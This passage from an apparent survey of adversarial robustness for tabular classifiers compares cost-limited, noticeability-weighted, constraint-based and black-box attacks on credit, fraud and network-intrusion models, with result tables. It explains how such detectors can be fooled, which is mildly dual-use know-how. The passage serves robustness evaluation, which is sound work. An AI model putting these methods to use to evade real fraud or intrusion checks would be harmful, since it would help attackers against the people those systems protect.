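The main objection is that a defender rarely knows an attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets and assumed others, such as $1,000 for a fake diploma. They reply that a defender needs only a lower limit on the costs, because a model that withstands attackers at those prices also withstands anyone who has to pay more.

Using a cautious lower limit for the attacker's costs is correct, but it can make the defender's model less accurate. Lower prices let the simulated attacker make more changes, and training against more changes usually reduces accuracy. Costs also differ between attackers. Someone who already owns a second card pays nothing to use it. Software that disguises a device may cost money to buy but almost nothing to reuse, so pricing each record separately leaves out the savings from repetition.

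Testing many budgets deals with part of this uncertainty. If every price is twice the true one, the curve keeps its shape, because halving all prices has the same effect as doubling the budget. Errors in relative prices are more serious. If a card cost $2 instead of $20, the plateau that starts at $0.30 would end at $2, and budgets of $1 and $3 would no longer allow the same changes.

### Weighting features by how noticeable they are

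If the attacker does need to get past a human reader, the budget can be looser for less important features, which readers check less closely. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) does this with an attack called LowProFool, which multiplies each feature's change rⱼ by a weight vⱼ and keeps the size of the result, ‖r ⊙ v‖, small.

Suppose income has a weight of 0.5 and number of pets has a weight of 0.05. A weighted L-infinity budget of 0.05 then lets income change by up to 0.1 on a min-max scale, and number of pets change across its whole range.

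Ballet and colleagues set each weight from the strength of the feature's correlation with the label. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool on neural networks for four credit data sets:

| Data | Success, LowProFool / DeepFool | Average L2 change | Average weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 86% / 100% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
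| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes larger changes than DeepFool on every data set, but puts more of them in features with low weights. An L2 budget would therefore favour DeepFool, while a weighted budget would favour LowProFool.

The weighted distances are small compared with the gaps between real records on three of the data sets. On Australian Credit, the average change was nearly four times the distance to the nearest real record, so "imperceptible" does not describe these changes well.

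The experiments involved no human readers, so it is unknown whether the weights match what people notice. A correlation also misses features that matter only in combination or whose effect isn't linear. In addition, LowProFool drops categorical features with no natural order and treats whole numbers as continuous.

### Constraints found in the data

Weights can make a change harder to notice without making the record possible. The relations between features that rule out impossible records usually come from experts. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, extract them automatically with methods from database research. Their system works in three stages:

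1. It searches a sample of data for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that can't all hold together. On a web page where 100% of the links are empty, for example, 20% can't lead to other sites.
2. A version of PGD adapted to tables, TabPGD, looks for a record that fools the model. It respects each feature's type and range, and tries to change few features by small amounts.
3. A solver moves the result to a nearby record that meets the mined constraints, and tries to keep the model fooled.

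The cost in the second stage combines a standardised L-infinity distance with the number of features changed. No expert has to set prices, but the cost isn't measured in money, so we can't use it to tell whether an attack would be profitable.

If mined constraints are too loose, the attack produces impossible records and the model looks too fragile. Constraints that are too strict forbid records that are possible but rare in the sample, which makes the model look too robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues accept rules that a few records in the sample break, so that one unusual record doesn't remove a useful rule. They report that their constraints balance the two errors better than those from an older method, which requires every record to obey every rule.

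Earlier researchers who used the older kind of constraint found success rates of at most 60% and concluded that constraints make models more robust. TabPGD reached 87.6% with the same kind of constraint, so the earlier attacks were probably too weak, like the gradient attacks on the botnet data.

### Black-box attacks with and without constraints

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* compares attacks that need only a model's outputs, in versions with and without constraints. The target is CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, which detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. The constrained versions round whole-number features and keep only the largest entry in each set of one-hot columns. These are the shares of 1,000 records on which the prediction changed:

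| Attack | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | – | 89.2% |

The study also gives less weight to successful attacks whose altered records are invalid or too far from the originals. For HopSkipJump without constraints, the typical distance was 147 and the limit was about 4, so the weighting reduced its success rate from 81.8% to a score of 0.12%. That score greatly understates the danger, since the constrained version of the same attack fooled the model on 42.9% of records and A2PM fooled it on 89.2%.

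The model's robustness rating depended on which attacks were used. The study's robustness score runs from 0 to 100, and its worst case uses the strongest attack for each goal. In the worst case, the model scored 73 with the unconstrained attacks, labeled "robust", and 13 with the constrained attacks and A2PM, labeled "not robust". Discounting invalid records therefore doesn't replace using an attack that produces valid ones.

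The study's limit on distance is loose. It equals 2 for each categorical feature plus the sizes of the numeric features' medians. Changing one category counts as 2, so an attack can change every category and stay within the limit. Constrained HopSkipJump had a typical distance of 4.0, which suggests it often changed both the protocol and the connection state. The study doesn't check whether the new combination could occur on a real network. It covers only one model and one data set, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

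### What each kind of limit can show

| Limit on the attack | What an evaluator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity or L2 distance | How far a record must move, on stated scales, before the attack succeeds | Whether the record is possible, noticeable or affordable |
| Outlier cut-off | Whether a statistical check would flag the record | Whether the record obeys exact rules |
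| Distance weighted by noticeability | Whether an attack can avoid the features that readers check | Whether real readers check those features |
| Feature constraints | Whether the record breaks any known rule | How much effort it takes to produce, and whether rules are missing |
| Cost | Whether an attacker with a given sum could succeed | What happens if the prices are wrong |
| Profit | Which records are worth attacking | The risk from attackers who don't want money |

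An evaluator can combine these limits, for example by using constraints to decide which altered records count and cost to limit how much an attacker can change. Under any of these limits, a weak search can still miss successful attacks. At the listed prices, changing all three payment features costs $20.30, so a budget of $30 should give the same result as no limit. The attack by Kireev and colleagues succeeded on 56.6% of records at $30 and on 68.2% with no limit. If both runs allowed the same changes, the search at $30 missed successful attacks on at least 11.6% of records.
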